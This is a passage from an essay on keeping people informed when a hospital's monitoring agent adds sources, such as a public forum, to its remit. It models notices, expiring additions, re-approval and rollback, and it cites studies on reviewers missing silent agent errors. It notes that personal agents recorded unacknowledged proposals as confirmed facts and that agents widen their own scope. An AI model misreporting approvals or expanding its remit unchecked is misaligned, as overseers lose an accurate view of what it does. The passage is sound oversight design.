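| Shared text file | 8.7 | 76.2% |
| MemoSync | 70.3 | 93.6% |

The accuracy figures are more informative than the number of checks, which isn't a fair comparison because MemoSync showed people the changes before the agent started work. People with the text file could open it whenever they liked, yet they knew least about what the agent had stored, probably because they lost track of the file as it grew. Operators could lose track of a versioned remit in a shared folder in the same way.

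The MemoSync group did not report a higher workload, which is encouraging, but two hours is a short time. Some of the developers who used the tool for a week wanted fewer confirmations, and a hospital team would have to handle them for years.

Even people who are checking an agent's work can miss a problem that raises no alarm. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some of the mistakes passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 mistakes (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A reviewer who feels confident about the remit may therefore still have missed something. The time people spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8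 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent mistake came immediately after a failure that the checks had caught, participants fixed it half the time. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and across the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one. I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the effect, but an operator shouldn't expect an incident to keep the team alert a month later.

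People watch a system less closely when it usually works, a problem psychologists call automation complacency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on it and argues that using AI agents weakens the skills people need to supervise them. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. One of its recommendations, rotating the reviewers, would be easy for a team of four.

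Companies have a similar problem with access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm which systems each employee still needs. Security staff often complain that managers approve the whole list without reading it. Employees may complain immediately if they lose access but rarely complain about keeping it, so a manager in a hurry has a reason to approve everything.

### From reading to understanding

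Like an approval request, a notice has to make the risk of a change visible. An operator can read "Added forum.example.com" and have no idea what it means for the hospital. "Added a public user forum, where anyone can post, to look for early complaints about outages" takes a few seconds longer to read but makes the main risk clear.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. It proposes auditing whether people understand the work. This would be much easier for the hospital, because its remit fits on a page. Once a quarter, one team member could write down from memory what the agent watches and who receives its reports, then compare that with the actual remit. If they leave out the forum, the notice about it failed, even if the email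 system shows that all four people opened it.

### A new source on day 3

Suppose the team starts the agent on day 1, and on day 3 the agent adds the user forum to the sources it monitors. The network settings allow this, but the forum turns out to be useless and wastes 20 minutes of the team's time a day. How long the forum stays depends on how the team finds out about the change.

If the only record is a log that nobody reads, the team will find out about the change by accident, perhaps when a strange claim in the report makes someone ask where it came from. If the chance of this is 1% each day, the average wait is 100 days, and there is a 40% chance that nobody has noticed after 90 days.

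With a monthly review, the first chance to notice the forum comes on day 30, 27 days after the agent added it. If each review has a 60% chance of catching the forum, the average wait is 27 + 30 × (0.4/0.6), or 47 days. This estimate is optimistic, because someone who accepted the forum at one review has probably got used to it by the next. If the hospital used OpenClaw's run history, the record of the day-3 run would have disappeared about three weeks before the first review. The reviewer would see the forum in the settings but couldn't look up why the agent had added it.

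A one-line notice in the daily report gives the team a chance to find out on day 3. If each of the four readers has a 30% chance of taking it in, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so someone knows within hours 76% of the time. If the notice appears only once and the team has no other safeguard, a missed change goes undetected until an accident reveals it, and the average delay is 0.24 × 100, or 24 days. With a monthly review as well, the average delay falls to 0.24 × 47, or about 11 days.

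| How the team finds out | Chance that someone knows on day 3 | Average wait | Time wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log that nobody reads | 0% | 100 days | 2,000 minutes |
| Monthly review | 0% | 47 days | 940 minutes |
| One-line notice | 76% | 24 days | 480 minutes |
| One-line notice and monthly review | 76% | 11 days | 226 minutes |

I made up the probabilities, and the monthly figures leave out accidental discoveries between reviews. But the notice gives four people a chance to act almost four weeks earlier, so it would do worse than a monthly review only if it were very easy to miss.

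### If people ignore the notices too

One objection to including a remit statement in every morning's email is that a team with too many alerts doesn't need another line to read. People learn to skip text that looks the same every day, and after a few months they may skip the notices next to it as well.

If each reader's chance of taking in the notice falls from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one of them does falls from 76% to 34%. If there is also a monthly review, the average wait before someone learns of the change rises from 11 days to 31. That is still shorter than the 47 days with the review alone, but the notice's extra lines may distract people from the security flaws in the same email.

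The hospital can reduce the risk by keeping notices rare and making them look different from routine text. The daily remit statement can go at the bottom, while a notice appears at the top only on days when the remit has changed. If the agent may add five metrics a quarter, the team will see a notice roughly every 18 days. Repairs, such as a corrected web address, can go in the log without a notice.

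The system shouldn't depend on people reading the notice. Each addition can expire after seven days unless someone confirms it, so the agent returns to its previous remit when everyone is too busy to look. Even if people read only 34% of notices, and remove the forum as soon as they read about it, it would last an average of 0.66 × 7, or less than five days. Some useful additions will lapse while people are on holiday, but the agent can propose them again. The original sources and metrics should not expire this way, since a busy week could otherwise stop the agent from monitoring critical flaws.

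Ordinary software has to enforce the expiry date, because an agent may remember an unanswered proposal as an approved one. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved after making proposals that the user never acknowledged. They recorded 86–100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. The hospital's agent could similarly record that the team had approved the forum when nobody had replied. The software should therefore keep the approval status in a field that the agent can't edit.

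### Starting again from an empty list

Expiry dates prompt only one check of each addition, soon after it appears. An addition that somebody confirmed in May could be useless by November, so the team also needs to review the whole remit from time to time.

In an ordinary review, people read the list of what the agent currently watches and decide what to remove, so anything they don't think about stays. In a re-approval from an empty list, the team first writes down what the agent should watch, without looking at the current list. Software then compares the two.

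Suppose the team writes down all five original sources and 18 metrics, then compares them with the six sources the agent now reads and the 24 metrics it now calculates. If every original item is still in use, one source (the forum) and six metrics have been added, and each needs a reason to stay. The comparison can also show that the remit has narrowed. If someone writes down "short outages" and the agent stopped reporting them in June, the team will find out. An ordinary review of the agent's current list wouldn't show this, because short outages are no longer on it.

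This method's weakness is that people forget things that rarely matter. A check on support contracts may be worth keeping even if it is useful only once a year. Before the team drops any unmatched items, it should therefore see the original reason for each one and when that item last led someone to act. Deciding on seven items at three minutes each would take about 20 minutes, which is reasonable every three months.

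### Reversing the change

Once the team understands a change, it still has to undo the change's effects, and researchers have studied this much less than how to help agents remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works about agents that keep information between tasks. It counted 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing how agents used it, and only 27 with undoing its effects.

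Deleting an entry may not remove all the information in it. Ding and colleagues point out that a fact can remain in a summary the agent wrote before someone deleted the original. Jarin and colleagues found that all five commercial assistants still revealed some personal details after the researchers used the deletion controls, though complete deletion greatly reduced the amount.

*Planarian* (2026) proposes saving an agent's files and running processes together with the changes it has made in outside services, so that people can restore them all to the same point in time. Otherwise, people could restore the settings while a database still contains the agent's changes. But the provider of an outside service controls what anyone can restore there.

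For the forum, the hospital could proceed in four steps.

1. Remove the forum from the current remit. Restoring the whole of version 14 would also undo any useful changes made since.
2. Block the forum in the network settings, so that an old note can't send the agent back there.
3. Find every note and metric that came from the forum, and delete those that no other source supports. This is practical only if the agent's memory records where each entry came from.
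4. Compare R with A after the next run. The forum should be gone, and the agent should have read the other five sources.

The team should also search the reports since day 3 for claims that came only from the forum. If it complained to a supplier because of a fake post, someone needs to write to the supplier and correct the complaint.
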